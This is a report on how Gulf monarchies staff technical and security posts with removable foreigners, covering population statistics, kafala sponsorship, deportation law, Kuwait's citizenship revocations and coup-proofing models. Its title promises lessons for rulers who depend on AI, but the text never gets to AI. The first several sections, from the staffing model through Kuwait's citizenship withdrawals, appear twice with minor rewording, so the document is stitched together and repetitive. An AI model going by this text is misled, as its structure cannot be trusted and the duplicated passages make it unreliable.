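# Reliance on foreign technical and security personnel in the Gulf monarchies, and what it suggests about rulers who depend on AI

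## What is the Gulf staffing model, and what makes foreign personnel removable?

The six Gulf monarchies, each governed by a ruling family, are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Together they form a regional bloc, the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Since the first oil booms, these states have had more work than their trained citizens could do, and they have filled the gap with foreigners. Most are labourers and domestic workers, but some are doctors, engineers, police officers and soldiers. These noncitizens have no political rights in the state where they live and very little chance of becoming citizens, however long they stay, and the state can send them home. In this report, "foreign personnel" means noncitizens in the technical and security posts on which the state itself depends.

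### The numbers

The Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM) at the Gulf Research Center collects the official statistics. Its *GCC* population table for 2024 gives noncitizen shares for four of the six states. Qatar and the UAE publish no breakdown by nationality, and by March 2026 researchers could no longer access the sources they had used to estimate one. The latest figures for those two states are the 2022 estimates in De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025). GLMM also has recent noncitizen shares of the private-sector workforce for every state except the UAE. The best available workforce figure for the UAE is from the International Labour Organization, reported in NPR's *Far from home, millions of migrant workers in the Gulf are trapped* (2026).

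| State | Noncitizens in the population | Noncitizens among workers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 88% (2022, estimate) | 99.4% of private sector (2024) | De Bel-Air; GLMM |
| UAE | 87% (2022, estimate) | over 92% of all workers (reported 2026) | De Bel-Air; NPR |
| Kuwait | 67.9% (end of 2024) | 95.8% of private sector (2024) | GLMM; GLMM |
| Bahrain | 53.4% (2024) | 81.9% of private sector (2023) | GLMM; GLMM |
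| Saudi Arabia | 44.4% (2024) | 79.7% of private sector (2024) | GLMM; GLMM |
| Oman | 43.2% (2024) | 78.0% of private sector (2024) | GLMM; GLMM |

Among the Gulf monarchies, citizens are a majority only in Oman and Saudi Arabia, and those majorities are shrinking. From 2022 to 2024, the citizen share of the population fell from 60 to 56.8 percent in Oman and from 58 to 55.6 percent in Saudi Arabia.

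Totals for the whole region are less certain. Gulf News' *Nearly half of GCC jobs face disruption within 20 years, officials warn* cites an official's count of 24.6 million workers in mid-2024, 19 million of them expatriates. The GCC's statistical office counted 37.1 million workers in 2025, according to OER Live's *Number of Workers in GCC Countries Increase From 2021 to 2025*. One year's growth can't explain a gap that size, so the two counts presumably cover different groups of workers. The proportions are compatible, since expatriates are 77 percent of the smaller total and noncitizen men alone are 66.5 percent of the larger one. All six governments have policies for replacing foreign workers with citizens (labour nationalisation), but noncitizen employment still grew at about 9.1 percent between 2021 and 2025, against 4.4 percent for citizens.

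### Oil income and public jobs

Political scientists call countries like these rentier states because their governments get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. A government that depends on taxes needs its people to earn money and hand over part of it, which gives them bargaining power. A rentier government gets its money from foreign buyers of oil and gas, and its main economic dealing with its citizens is to pass some of that money on.

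Davidson, in *Expatriates and the Gulf Monarchies*, writes that citizens get generous housing, free education and health care, and often substantial social security payments. He points out that governments have to control exactly who qualifies, since every new citizen reduces the others' share. Citizenship also gives almost any citizen, whatever their schooling or family, a higher status than most foreigners. Some have also made money from their citizenship. Where the law required a local partner to hold 51 percent of a company, a citizen could lend his name to a foreigner's business and collect a share while the foreigner ran it.

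GLMM's figures for 2015 imply that about 349,000 Kuwaitis had jobs, only about 70,000 of them in the private sector. Almost all the others, about four-fifths of the total, worked for the state. In 2024 Kuwait's private sector still employed only about 74,000 citizens among its 1.74 million workers, and Qatar's employed about 10,000. Oman has less oil to share out, and the IMF found that 56 percent of working Omanis were in private firms, though Omanis still prefer government posts for the security, pay and easier hours. So citizens mostly do administrative work, while foreigners do most of the rest, including a good deal of skilled work that no government could leave undone for long.

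### One engineer's residence, step by step

The legal basis of the Gulf staffing model is kafala, the sponsorship system that ties a foreigner's residence permit to an employer or other sponsor. Zahra (2019), in *The Legal Framework of the Sponsorship Systems of the GCC Countries*, compared the rules of the six states and found the same basic design in each. The law treats foreign workers as temporary contract labour, not as immigrants. Interior ministries regulate and run the system, so the institution that grants residence also enforces its own decisions, without intervention by courts. Employers do much of the day-to-day enforcement.

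When a company in Abu Dhabi wants to hire a power engineer from India, the most important rules are in the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (29) of 2021 Regarding Entry And Residence Of Aliens* (2021).

The company recruits an employee from abroad and sponsors him. He enters on a visa, and a federal identity and citizenship authority issues him a residence permit for a fixed period. Only that authority can renew or cancel it. The permit allows him to bring his family, whose stay depends on his.

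Once he is at work, he and the company must both notify the authority of any change in his job or dispute between them. He can't simply accept a better offer from another company. Anyone who employs a foreigner in breach of the rules faces a fine of 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600). The company that brought him in faces the same fine if it lets him work for someone else without the proper procedure, unless it reports that he has left. These fines give every employer a reason to keep track of its foreign workers on the state's behalf.

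Whether a foreign engineer's contract is renewed depends a lot on his relations with his boss. For *The Iran War and the Noncitizen Question in the GCC*, Siddiqui (2026) interviewed ten Gulf residents, nine of them noncitizens, in the spring of 2026, while Iran was striking the region during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One South Asian employee said that companies needed employees' consent to cut their pay, and that people consented because they needed the employer's goodwill to get the next contract, and the contract to get the next permit. The sample is small, but all ten were skilled and at least middle class, so they had more bargaining power than most.

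If the engineer loses his job and his permit ends, he has a grace period to leave the country or find a new basis for staying. The decree-law leaves its length to the implementing regulations. After that he owes a fine for each day he stays, and if he doesn't pay, he risks up to three months in prison and a deportation order. Under rules adopted in 2009, Bahrain gave a foreigner whose permit had ended 30 days to move to a new employer and did not let him work in the meantime. Siddiqui wants Gulf governments to give skilled workers twelve months.

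How much the engineer fears all this depends on his outside option, meaning what he could earn or enjoy if he left his employer. NPR spoke to Daffodils Guevarra, a Filipino doctor who has worked in Dubai for nearly 20 years. She earns around $160,000 a year and estimates she would earn around $25,000 in the Philippines. With a gap that wide, a government doesn't need to deport many doctors to make the rest careful. Researchers call the constant possibility of removal "deportability", and it affects how people behave even when nobody is deported.

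The government can deport the engineer while he still has his job, even if he has committed no offence. The head of the authority may cancel any visa or permit at any time for reasons of "public interest". He or the federal attorney general may also deport a foreigner with a valid permit if public interest, security, morals or health requires it, or if the foreigner has no apparent means of living. The order can cover the foreigner's dependent family. Officials may hold the engineer for 30 days, and then for a similar period again, while they arrange his departure. If he has a business or property to wind up, he can get time to do so by providing a guarantee. He may not return without the authority's permission.

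### What a court can review

Courts are involved in parts of this process. They can hear the engineer's dispute with his employer, and judges in Dubai have ruled that companies may not confiscate passports. They also try offences under the residence law, such as forging a permit. A judge can order a foreigner deported after a criminal conviction, which lawyers call judicial deportation, as Gulf News' *UAE updates residency violations leading to deportation* explains.

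Officials order administrative deportations, and the UAE's decree-law contains no procedure for appealing them in court. A deportee can ask the authorities to reconsider. In Dubai, the request is made through the public prosecution's website, according to the UAE government's *Deportation from the UAE*. Dubai set up a tribunal in 2025 that brings more judicial oversight to deportation, partly to protect creditors' claims when a debtor leaves the country. Afridi & Angell's *Deportation in the UAE* (2025), a law firm's briefing, treats this as a significant step, but the tribunal covers only Dubai, so it doesn't help an engineer in Abu Dhabi.

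In Kuwait, a 1981 decree-law keeps residence and deportation decisions out of the courts altogether. A Kuwaiti lawyer argues in Taher Group's *Deprtation of Expats without judicial supervision is unfair and contradicts the Constitution* that this rule is unconstitutional. The advocacy site Migrant-Rights reported in *Thousands of migrants detained and deported across GCC* (2023) that about 97 percent of the 30,000 people Kuwait deported in 2022 left on administrative orders rather than court orders.

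The engineer can sue over wages and defend himself against a criminal charge, but his employer and officials control renewal, cancellation and administrative removal, which matter most for whether he stays.

### What had changed by 2026

Several Gulf governments have reduced employers' control over foreign workers. A 2006 law in Bahrain let foreigners change jobs without their employer's approval, although since 2011 they have had to serve a year first. Qatar ended exit permits (the employer's permission to leave the country) for most workers, then in 2020 dropped the requirement for approval to change jobs. Saudi Arabia eased both rules for most private-sector employees in 2021. But since July 2025, foreigners in Kuwait's private sector have again needed their employer's approval to leave the country. The Global Detention Project (2026), a research group that monitors immigration detention,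 still described Kuwait's visas as employer-tied in July 2026.

Skilled workers cannot yet move freely. A brief from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, still recommends that all six states let highly skilled workers change employers within a country, but only in occupations with a shortage.

Golden visas go further, giving long-term residence without an employer as sponsor. All six states now offer some version. In Siddiqui's view, only the UAE grants them at all generously on merit; Saudi Arabia and Qatar offer better benefits but seldom issue them. Holders who lose their jobs can stay, but the visa provides no income. One of Siddiqui's interviewees, unemployed and living on investments, was already discussing emigration with her family. Since 2021 the UAE has also had a route to citizenship for the most highly skilled, which Siddiqui calls possible in theory but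 criticises as opaque and highly restrictive.

None of this limits the state's own power to remove people. The UAE's decree-law allows the authority to cancel "any" permit and makes no exception for golden visas. Holders no longer depend on an employer, but they still have to avoid displeasing the interior authorities, which matters more to a ruler who worries about loyalty. Long residence does not create a right to remain either. Some children and grandchildren of immigrants were born in the Gulf and have never lived anywhere else, yet as noncitizens they still live on renewable permits.

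### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

Even citizenship is no longer permanently secure in Kuwait. The government began a review of old citizenship files that intensified after Emir Mishal took the throne in late 2023, and withdrawals sped up sharply from October 2024. By 15 April 2026, the Newsroom Initiative, which independently tracks decrees in the Official Gazette, had recorded more than 71,059 cases, or about 4.6 percent of all Kuwaitis, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*.

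Other counts are lower. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) reports more than 50,000 since September 2024. A Kuwaiti academic estimates that 250,000 to 300,000 people have been affected, including spouses, children and grandchildren who held their nationality through a family member. I would not rely on this single estimate, but families do lose citizenship together.

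## What is the Gulf staffing model, and what makes foreign personnel removable?

The six Gulf monarchies are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Ruling families govern all six, which form a regional bloc called the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Since the first oil booms, these states have had too few trained citizens for the work they need done. They have filled the gap with foreigners, mostly labourers and domestic workers, but also doctors, engineers, police officers and soldiers. Noncitizens, meaning residents without the state's nationality, have no political rights and very little chance of becoming citizens, however long they stay. The state can also send them home. Foreign personnel are the noncitizens in technical and security posts on which the state itself depends.

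### The numbers

The Gulf Research Center's Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM) collects the official statistics. Its GCC population table for 2024 has noncitizen shares for four of the six states. Qatar and the UAE publish no breakdown by nationality, and by March 2026 researchers had lost access to the sources they had used to estimate one. The latest figures for those two states are the 2022 estimates in De Bel-Air's *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (2025). GLMM also has recent noncitizen shares of the private-sector workforce for every state except the UAE. The best available workforce figure for the UAE is from the International Labour Organization, cited in NPR's *Far from home, millions of migrant workers in the Gulf are trapped* (2026).

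| State | Noncitizens in the population | Noncitizens among workers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 88% (2022, estimate) | 99.4% of private sector (2024) | De Bel-Air; GLMM |
| UAE | 87% (2022, estimate) | over 92% of all workers (reported 2026) | De Bel-Air; NPR |
| Kuwait | 67.9% (end of 2024) | 95.8% of private sector (2024) | GLMM |
| Bahrain | 53.4% (2024) | 81.9% of private sector (2023) | GLMM |
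| Saudi Arabia | 44.4% (2024) | 79.7% of private sector (2024) | GLMM |
| Oman | 43.2% (2024) | 78.0% of private sector (2024) | GLMM |

Citizens are a majority only in Oman and Saudi Arabia, and their share is shrinking in both. Between 2022 and 2024, it fell from 60 to 56.8 percent of the population in Oman and from 58 to 55.6 percent in Saudi Arabia.

Estimates of the whole region's workforce differ. Gulf News' *Nearly half of GCC jobs face disruption within 20 years, officials warn* cites an official's count of 24.6 million workers in mid-2024, 19 million of them expatriates. The GCC's statistical office counted 37.1 million workers in 2025, according to OER Live's *Number of Workers in GCC Countries Increase From 2021 to 2025*. One year's growth can't explain a gap that size, so the two counts presumably cover different groups of workers. The proportions are still compatible, since expatriates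 are 77 percent of the smaller total and noncitizen men alone are 66.5 percent of the larger one. Gulf governments have policies to replace foreign workers with citizens (labour nationalisation), but noncitizen employment still grew at about 9.1 percent between 2021 and 2025, compared with 4.4 percent for citizens.

### Oil income and public jobs

Political scientists call countries like these rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work. A government that lives on taxes needs its people to earn and to hand over part of what they earn, which gives them bargaining power. A rentier government gets its money from foreign buyers of oil and gas, and its main economic dealing with its citizens is to pass some of that money on.

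Gulf citizens receive generous housing, free education and health care, and often substantial social security payments, according to Davidson's *Expatriates and the Gulf Monarchies*. He points out that governments have to control exactly who qualifies, or the national wealth spreads too thin. Citizenship also brings status, since almost any citizen, whatever their schooling or background, ranks above most foreigners. Some citizens have also made money from their nationality. Where the law required a local partner to hold 51 percent of a company, a citizen could lend his name to a foreigner's business and collect a share while the foreigner ran it.

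GLMM's figures for 2015 imply that about 349,000 Kuwaitis had jobs, only about 70,000 of them in the private sector. Almost all the others worked for the state. By 2024 Kuwait's private sector still had only about 74,000 citizens among its 1.74 million workers, and Qatar's had about 10,000 citizens. In Oman, which has less oil to share out, the IMF found 56 percent of working citizens in the private sector, though government jobs still attract Omanis with better security, higher pay and easier conditions. Across most of the region, citizens staff the government offices and foreigners do much of the other work, including a good deal of skilled work that no state could leave undone for long.

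### One engineer's residence, step by step

The legal basis of this staffing model is kafala, the sponsorship system that ties a foreigner's residence permit to an employer or other sponsor. Zahra (2019), in *The Legal Framework of the Sponsorship Systems of the GCC Countries*, compared the rules of the six states and found the same basic design in each. The law treats foreign workers as temporary contract labour, not as immigrants. Interior ministries regulate and run the system, so the institution that grants residence also enforces its own decisions, without intervention by the courts. Employers do much of the day-to-day enforcement.

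If a company in Abu Dhabi wants to hire a power engineer from India, the most important rules are in the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (29) of 2021 Regarding Entry And Residence Of Aliens*.

The company recruits the foreign worker abroad and sponsors him. He enters on a visa, and a federal identity and citizenship authority then issues him a fixed-term residence permit, which it also renews or cancels. The permit allows him to bring his family, whose stay then depends on his.

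Once a foreign employee is at work, he and the company must both notify the authority of any change in his job and any dispute between them. He can't take a better offer elsewhere without following the proper procedure. Anyone who employs a foreigner in breach of the rules faces a fine of 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600). The company that brought him in faces the same fine if it lets him work for somebody else without that procedure, but it can avoid the fine by reporting that he has left. This gives every employer a reason to keep track of its foreign employees for the state.

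Whether a foreign engineer's contract is renewed depends a lot on his relations with his boss. Siddiqui (2026), in *The Iran War and the Noncitizen Question in the GCC*, interviewed ten Gulf residents, nine of them noncitizens, in the spring of 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran and the Iranian strikes on the Gulf that followed. One South Asian employee said that companies needed employees' consent to cut their pay, and that people consented because they needed the employer's goodwill to get the next contract, and the next contract to get the next permit. The sample is small, but all ten people were skilled and at least middle class, so they probably had more bargaining power than most.

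If the engineer loses his job and his permit ends, he has a grace period to leave the country or find a new basis for staying. The decree-law leaves the length of this period to the implementing regulations. After that he owes a fine for each extra day he stays, and if he doesn't pay he risks prison or a second fine, and a court may order his deportation. Under Bahrain's 2009 rules, a foreigner whose permit had ended got 30 days to move to a new employer and could not work in the meantime. Siddiqui wants Gulf governments to give skilled workers twelve months.

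How much the engineer fears removal depends on his outside option, meaning what he could earn or enjoy if he left his employer. NPR spoke to Daffodils Guevarra, a Filipino doctor who has worked in Dubai for nearly 20 years. She earns around $160,000 a year there and would earn around $25,000 in the Philippines. When the gap is that wide, a government doesn't need to deport many doctors to make the rest careful. The constant possibility of being deported, which affects how people behave even when no one is deported, is called deportability.

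The state can deport the engineer even if he still has his job and has committed no offence. The head of the authority may cancel any visa or permit at any time in the public interest. He or the federal attorney general may also deport a foreigner who holds a valid permit if public interest, security, morals or health requires it, or if the foreigner has no apparent means of living. The order can cover the dependent family. Officials may detain the engineer for up to 30 days, and then for another similar period, while they arrange his departure. If he has a business or property to wind up, he can get time to do so by providing a guarantee. He may not return without the authority's permission.

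### What a court can review

Courts are involved in parts of this process. They can hear the engineer's dispute with his employer, and judges in Dubai have ruled that companies may not confiscate passports. They also try offences under the residence law, such as forging a permit. A judge can order a foreigner deported after a criminal conviction, which lawyers call judicial deportation, according to Gulf News' *UAE updates residency violations leading to deportation*.

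Administrative deportation is ordered by an official, and the UAE's decree-law contains no procedure for appealing against it in court. A deportee can instead ask the authorities to reconsider. In Dubai, the request goes to the public prosecution through its website, according to the UAE government's *Deportation from the UAE*. Dubai set up a tribunal in 2025 that brings more judicial oversight to deportation, partly to protect creditors' claims when a debtor leaves the country. *Deportation in the UAE* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Afridi & Angell, treats this as a significant step. However, the tribunal covers only Dubai, so it doesn't help an engineer in Abu Dhabi.

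Kuwait is more explicit, with a 1981 decree-law that keeps residence and deportation out of the courts altogether. A Kuwaiti lawyer attacks this rule in Taher Group's *Deprtation of Expats without judicial supervision is unfair and contradicts the Constitution*. The advocacy site Migrant-Rights reported in *Thousands of migrants detained and deported across GCC* (2023) that about 97 percent of the 30,000 people Kuwait deported in 2022 left on administrative orders, without going before a judge.

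The engineer can sue over wages and defend himself against a criminal charge, but his employer and officials control renewal, cancellation and administrative removal, the decisions that matter most for whether he stays.

### What had changed by 2026

Several Gulf governments have reduced employers' control over foreign workers. A 2006 law in Bahrain let foreigners change jobs without their employer's approval, although since 2011 they have had to work for the employer for a year first. Qatar dropped the approval requirement in 2020, having already ended exit permits (the employer's permission to leave the country) for most workers. Saudi Arabia eased both rules for most private-sector employees in 2021. Since July 2025, however, Kuwait has required foreigners in its private sector to get their employer's approval to leave the country. The Global Detention Project (2026), a research group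 that monitors immigration detention, still described Kuwait's visas as tied to an employer in July 2026.

Even skilled foreign workers can't yet move freely between employers. A brief from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, recommends that all six Gulf states let them change employers within a country, at least in occupations with a labor shortage.

Golden visas go further, because they are long-term permits that need no employer as sponsor. All six states now offer some version. Siddiqui regards the UAE as the only one that grants them at all generously on merit; Saudi Arabia and Qatar attach better benefits to theirs but seldom issue them. A holder who loses a job can stay, but the visa provides no income. One of Siddiqui's interviewees, whose family was living in the UAE on its investments, said that rising costs had already led them to discuss emigrating. Since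 2021 the UAE has also had a route to citizenship for the most highly skilled. Siddiqui calls it possible in theory, and notes complaints that it is opaque and highly restrictive.

None of this limits the state's own power to remove people. The UAE can cancel any kind of permit, and the decree-law makes no exception for golden visas. A golden visa holder no longer has to please an employer but still has to avoid displeasing the authorities, which matters more to a ruler who worries about loyalty. Long residence doesn't create a right to remain either. Some noncitizens in the Gulf are the children or grandchildren of immigrants and have lived there all their lives, yet most of them also have to keep renewing their permits.

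### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

In Kuwait, even citizenship is no longer secure. The government's review of old citizenship files intensified after Emir Mishal came to the throne in late 2023, and withdrawals sped up sharply from October 2024. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent tracker that monitors decrees in the Official Gazette, had recorded more than 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. That is about 4.6 percent of all Kuwaitis.

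Estimates of how many people have lost Kuwaiti citizenship vary widely. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) reports more than 50,000 since September 2024. A Kuwaiti academic estimates that 250,000 to 300,000 people are affected, including spouses, children and grandchildren who held their nationality through someone else. The larger figure is one scholar's estimate, though whole families do lose citizenship together. The April count is already out of date. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported in October that the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar was among those 415, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) followed on 6 December.

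The government says the campaign corrects fraud, forgery and irregular paperwork, and since December 2024 it has been able to use DNA tests to find cases. Foreign wives account for most cases, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities*, so technical staff are not the main group affected. But the campaign has also reached people to whom Kuwait had granted citizenship for their skill. The same group's *Citizens’ rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* counts about 681 people who had received citizenship for merit or "noble deeds", including Muthana Al-Sartawi, a surgeon with a patented technique for knee replacement.

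*Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), by ADHRB, an advocacy group critical of the government, describes two legal changes. A decree-law of April 2026 treats nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which leaves the courts very little to review, and amendments in July ended naturalisation through residence or official discretion. A foreign engineer in Kuwait can no longer become a citizen by either route, and one who did so years ago has little protection if the government decides to revoke his nationality. If he has no other nationality, he becomes stateless and there may be no country to deport him to, but the government can still take away his identity papers, his access to services and his public job. Bahrain, by contrast, has naturalised selected foreigners.

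Rulers have usually had to govern through officers, senior officials and rich families, who had relatives and followers of their own and were hard to remove. A foreign engineer or officer in the Gulf mostly lacks that kind of backing, and an official can end his stay with a signature. Removing one engineer is much easier than doing without engineers, a difference that can be studied in past mass expulsions. Still, rulers stand to gain a lot if staffing the state with removable outsiders frees them from depending on the loyalty of a domestic elite, and the Gulf record can test whether it does.

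## Why would a ruler prefer foreigners to citizens?

Most research on foreigners in the Gulf is about economics. Davidson argues that they are also a political asset because their large numbers help keep the ruling families in power. *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (Barany 2020) makes a narrower case about foreigners in uniform, based on more than 150 interviews in the region between 2011 and 2019.

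### Status, silence and easy dismissal

Davidson's first argument is about the status citizens enjoy over foreigners. For many years, he writes, citizens could jump queues ahead of expatriates and win arguments with traffic police, especially if the other driver was an expatriate. This status costs the treasury almost nothing, which is useful to a ruler who otherwise pays for loyalty with houses and salaries and whose oil income fluctuates.

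Davidson's second argument is that foreigners form "silent constituencies" for the status quo. Most stay for two to five years, earn more than they could at home and plan to leave, so they mainly want the country to stay calm while they save. Almost everyone who took part in the Gulf protests that began in 2011 was a citizen. Expatriates were a tiny fraction of the several hundred people arrested for political reasons, and none of the protesters who had died in Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Oman by the time Davidson wrote was an expatriate. Foreign labourers sometimes riot, but usually over unpaid wages or unsafe sites, and a government can settle the complaint and deport a few ringleaders. Their embassies rarely object, because their home countries need the money that workers send back. In September 2013 Nepal's ambassador to Qatar called the country an "open jail" for Nepalis, and her government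 recalled her within days of the British press reporting it.

Foreigners' silence is weak evidence of loyalty, though. Davidson's best example of active support is a petition for unity under the king, which Bahrain's Federation of Expatriate Associations started in the summer of 2013 with the aim of collecting 100,000 signatures. The king's officials could cancel the permits of the people asked to sign, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought. The difference between loyalty and silence hardly matters to a ruler in a quiet year but matters a lot in a crisis, because people who keep quiet for fear of deportation have no particular reason to help him, and their fear fades if his officials lose control.

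Barany writes about contract soldiers, foreigners whom a Gulf force hires individually rather than borrowing from another army. He says they generally have no political interests and seldom take part in attempts to overthrow a government. They tend to have no social links to the local population, so the state can deploy them against citizens with more confidence. They are relatively cheap, and their deaths cause little public anger in the country that employs them. The state can also dismiss them without political repercussions, whereas dismissing citizens would upset local families. In March 2013, Bahrain sacked 180 Pakistanis from its defence force for breaches of discipline and deported them.

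There is some direct evidence, at least from Abu Dhabi, that rulers want soldiers who have as little as possible in common with the people they might have to fight. Davidson describes documents that the New York Times obtained in 2011 about a secret force of 800 Colombians and South Africans. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi had hired the founder of the American security company Blackwater to build it. The force's tasks included putting down internal revolts, and Blackwater's founder had instructions to recruit no Muslims, because they "could not be counted on to kill fellow Muslims".

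### Or are there just too few willing citizens?

Barany also gives a good reason to doubt that politics explains most of the hiring. Young men in Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait, the three richest Gulf monarchies, have little economic incentive to enlist, just as they have little to work as janitors or on building sites. These countries have the highest proportions of foreign soldiers. Oman is poorer, and Omanis regard military service as prestigious and fairly well paid. The country has the fewest foreign soldiers, and its citizens do virtually every job in the armed forces.

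Several Gulf policies would be hard to explain if rulers hired foreigners because they feared their own citizens. Oman's Sultan Qaboos spent decades replacing foreigners in his forces with Omanis. Between 2013 and 2017, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE introduced conscription for male citizens, which gives military training to the people the rulers supposedly fear. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia reserve their National Guards for citizens.

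Bahrain's security forces recruit heavily abroad, even though its citizens are less affluent than Qataris or Emiratis and can't be as selective about work. The ruling family is Sunni, while most citizens have historically been Shia, with a long record of protest against discrimination. Barany writes that Bahrain has granted citizenship to foreign soldiers to raise the Sunni share of the citizenry. A shortage of willing citizens can explain most of the foreigners in Qatar's ranks, but Bahrain's government seems to be avoiding a large group of citizens who would be available.

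### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The paper also presents a mathematical model of when the dilemma arises.

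The model has a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses which social group the general comes from, how competent he is and how many military resources he gets. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge faces a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

The size of the outside threat is T, measured against the ruler's own security force, which has size 1. The general's competence is θ and his resources are m, so his effective strength is θm. His chance of beating the ruler's security force is θm / (θm + 1), and his chance of beating the outside threat is θm / (θm + T). If he stays loyal and survives, he keeps b, the benefit his social group gets from the existing order. Personal rule is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and attempting a coup costs c. Comparing the two choices, the general stays loyal if T is at least

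T* = (θm / c) × [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)]

A bigger outside threat makes a general more loyal. If he seizes power, he has to fight the enemy himself, and he has little reason to risk his life for a throne that the enemy will probably take.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the general's privileges matter. Suppose his effective strength is 4, which gives him an 80 percent chance of beating the ruler's guard, and staging a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1. If he comes from a privileged group with b = 0.6, he stays loyal when the threat is of size 4 or more, but if he comes from a group with b = 0.1, he stays loyal only when it is 24 or more.

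On this reasoning, a ruler should avoid outsiders. McMahon and Slantchev find that the ruler picks the most competent general available, usually from the most privileged group or from one of a few groups privileged enough to still be loyal. In the Gulf, that would mean promoting a relative rather than hiring a foreigner.

The result depends on the explicit assumption that "Every general is a would-be ruler". Foreigners in the Gulf mostly aren't, because they have no claim to the throne and no tribe or family behind them, and few citizens would accept them. Suppose that winning a coup is worth only 0.2, rather than 1, to the outsider with b = 0.1. With an 80 percent chance of success, the prize is worth at most 0.16. That is only 0.06 more than he already has, which is less than the 0.1 deducted for staging a coup, so he stays loyal however small the outside threat is. The case for foreigners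 therefore depends on them being unable to use the power they might seize.

In the model, no coups happen when the ruler and the general both know the size of the outside threat. If the ruler can't keep a general loyal with a full-strength army, she gives him fewer resources and accepts a weaker defense against the outside enemy. Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. She keeps the army small if she expects a small threat, which is safe until a large one arrives. But if she builds up the army for a large threat that turns out to be small, the general has both the means and the motive to take over. Hiring foreigners doesn't solve this part of the problem, since a foreign commander or intelligence adviser may also know more than the ruler.

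Rulers can also make a coup less likely to succeed by organizing their armed forces so that no group can easily overthrow them, a practice called coup-proofing. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, argued in 2011 that the region's ruling families had done this by splitting their forces into separate bodies, often under different relatives. No single commander controls enough troops to take the capital, and each force can block the others. This division also makes the forces less effective against an invader, because they can't easily combine. Oil money makes that weakness easier to bear, since it pays for duplicate forces that a poor state couldn't afford.

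Barany reports that foreign soldiers overwhelmingly fill the lowest ranks, while officer posts generally require citizenship. Since officers usually lead coups, the people best placed to organise one are still citizens. Foreign troops make a coup harder, though, because an officer has to persuade men who don't share his grievances and who can lose their jobs and residence at once if it fails.

### Loyalty and competence

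Rulers need ministers, advisers and engineers as well as soldiers, and the usual worry in filling these posts is that the most able people are the least loyal. Gehlbach writes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of this trade-off in autocracies. In their model, a ruler hires a deputy, or vizier, to deal with an enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is, and therefore when he would gain from betraying the ruler. Less competent viziers betray less often and accept lower pay, so the ruler may prefer one. The ruler still avoids viziers who can't tell a weak enemy from a strong one at all, because they would waste resources.

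McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in this model does not affect the ability to defeat the enemy. If an incompetent vizier also makes defeat more likely, hiring him to save money looks much less attractive. In their own model, competence is free while resources cost money, so the ruler does better with an able general and a smaller army. The disagreement is partly about what the job requires. A ruler may be able to tolerate a mediocre adviser whose main task is to judge rumours of plots, but a mediocre engineer in charge of a power grid is dangerous even if he is loyal.

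The most relevant model for skilled foreigners is in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016). In each period, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and also decides how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of surviving. If the dictator falls, the next one may hire people who are out of work. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, presumably because able people have less to fear from a change of ruler, since the next ruler will want them too. Dictators who care about economic performance therefore hire more competent people and lose power sooner.

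A foreign power engineer could work for a new government, which would still need electricity, or find a job in another country. He therefore has little reason to plot against the ruler, and almost as little to take risks for him. Barany argues that foreigners have no political interests, which would reassure a ruler worried about plots, but the same indifference is a weakness if he needs people to stand by him.

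Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can betray a ruler by failing to stop an uprising as well as by staging a coup. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to fight for the old one. In Paine's model, a competent army is loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the ruling elite.

Foreign soldiers may or may not feel threatened in that way. A Pakistani private who expects a new government to keep him, or at worst send him home, has little stake in the outcome. In 2010 a man who worked for the police and lived in a Bahraini settlement for Sunnis in the security services told the New York Times that the Shia would mutilate every Sunni in the country if they took control. Davidson quotes him in his discussion of naturalisation. A man who believes that has a strong reason to defend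 the monarchy, whatever his wage. He is loyal more because of this fear than because he lacks local ties, and the fear depends on the conflict continuing.

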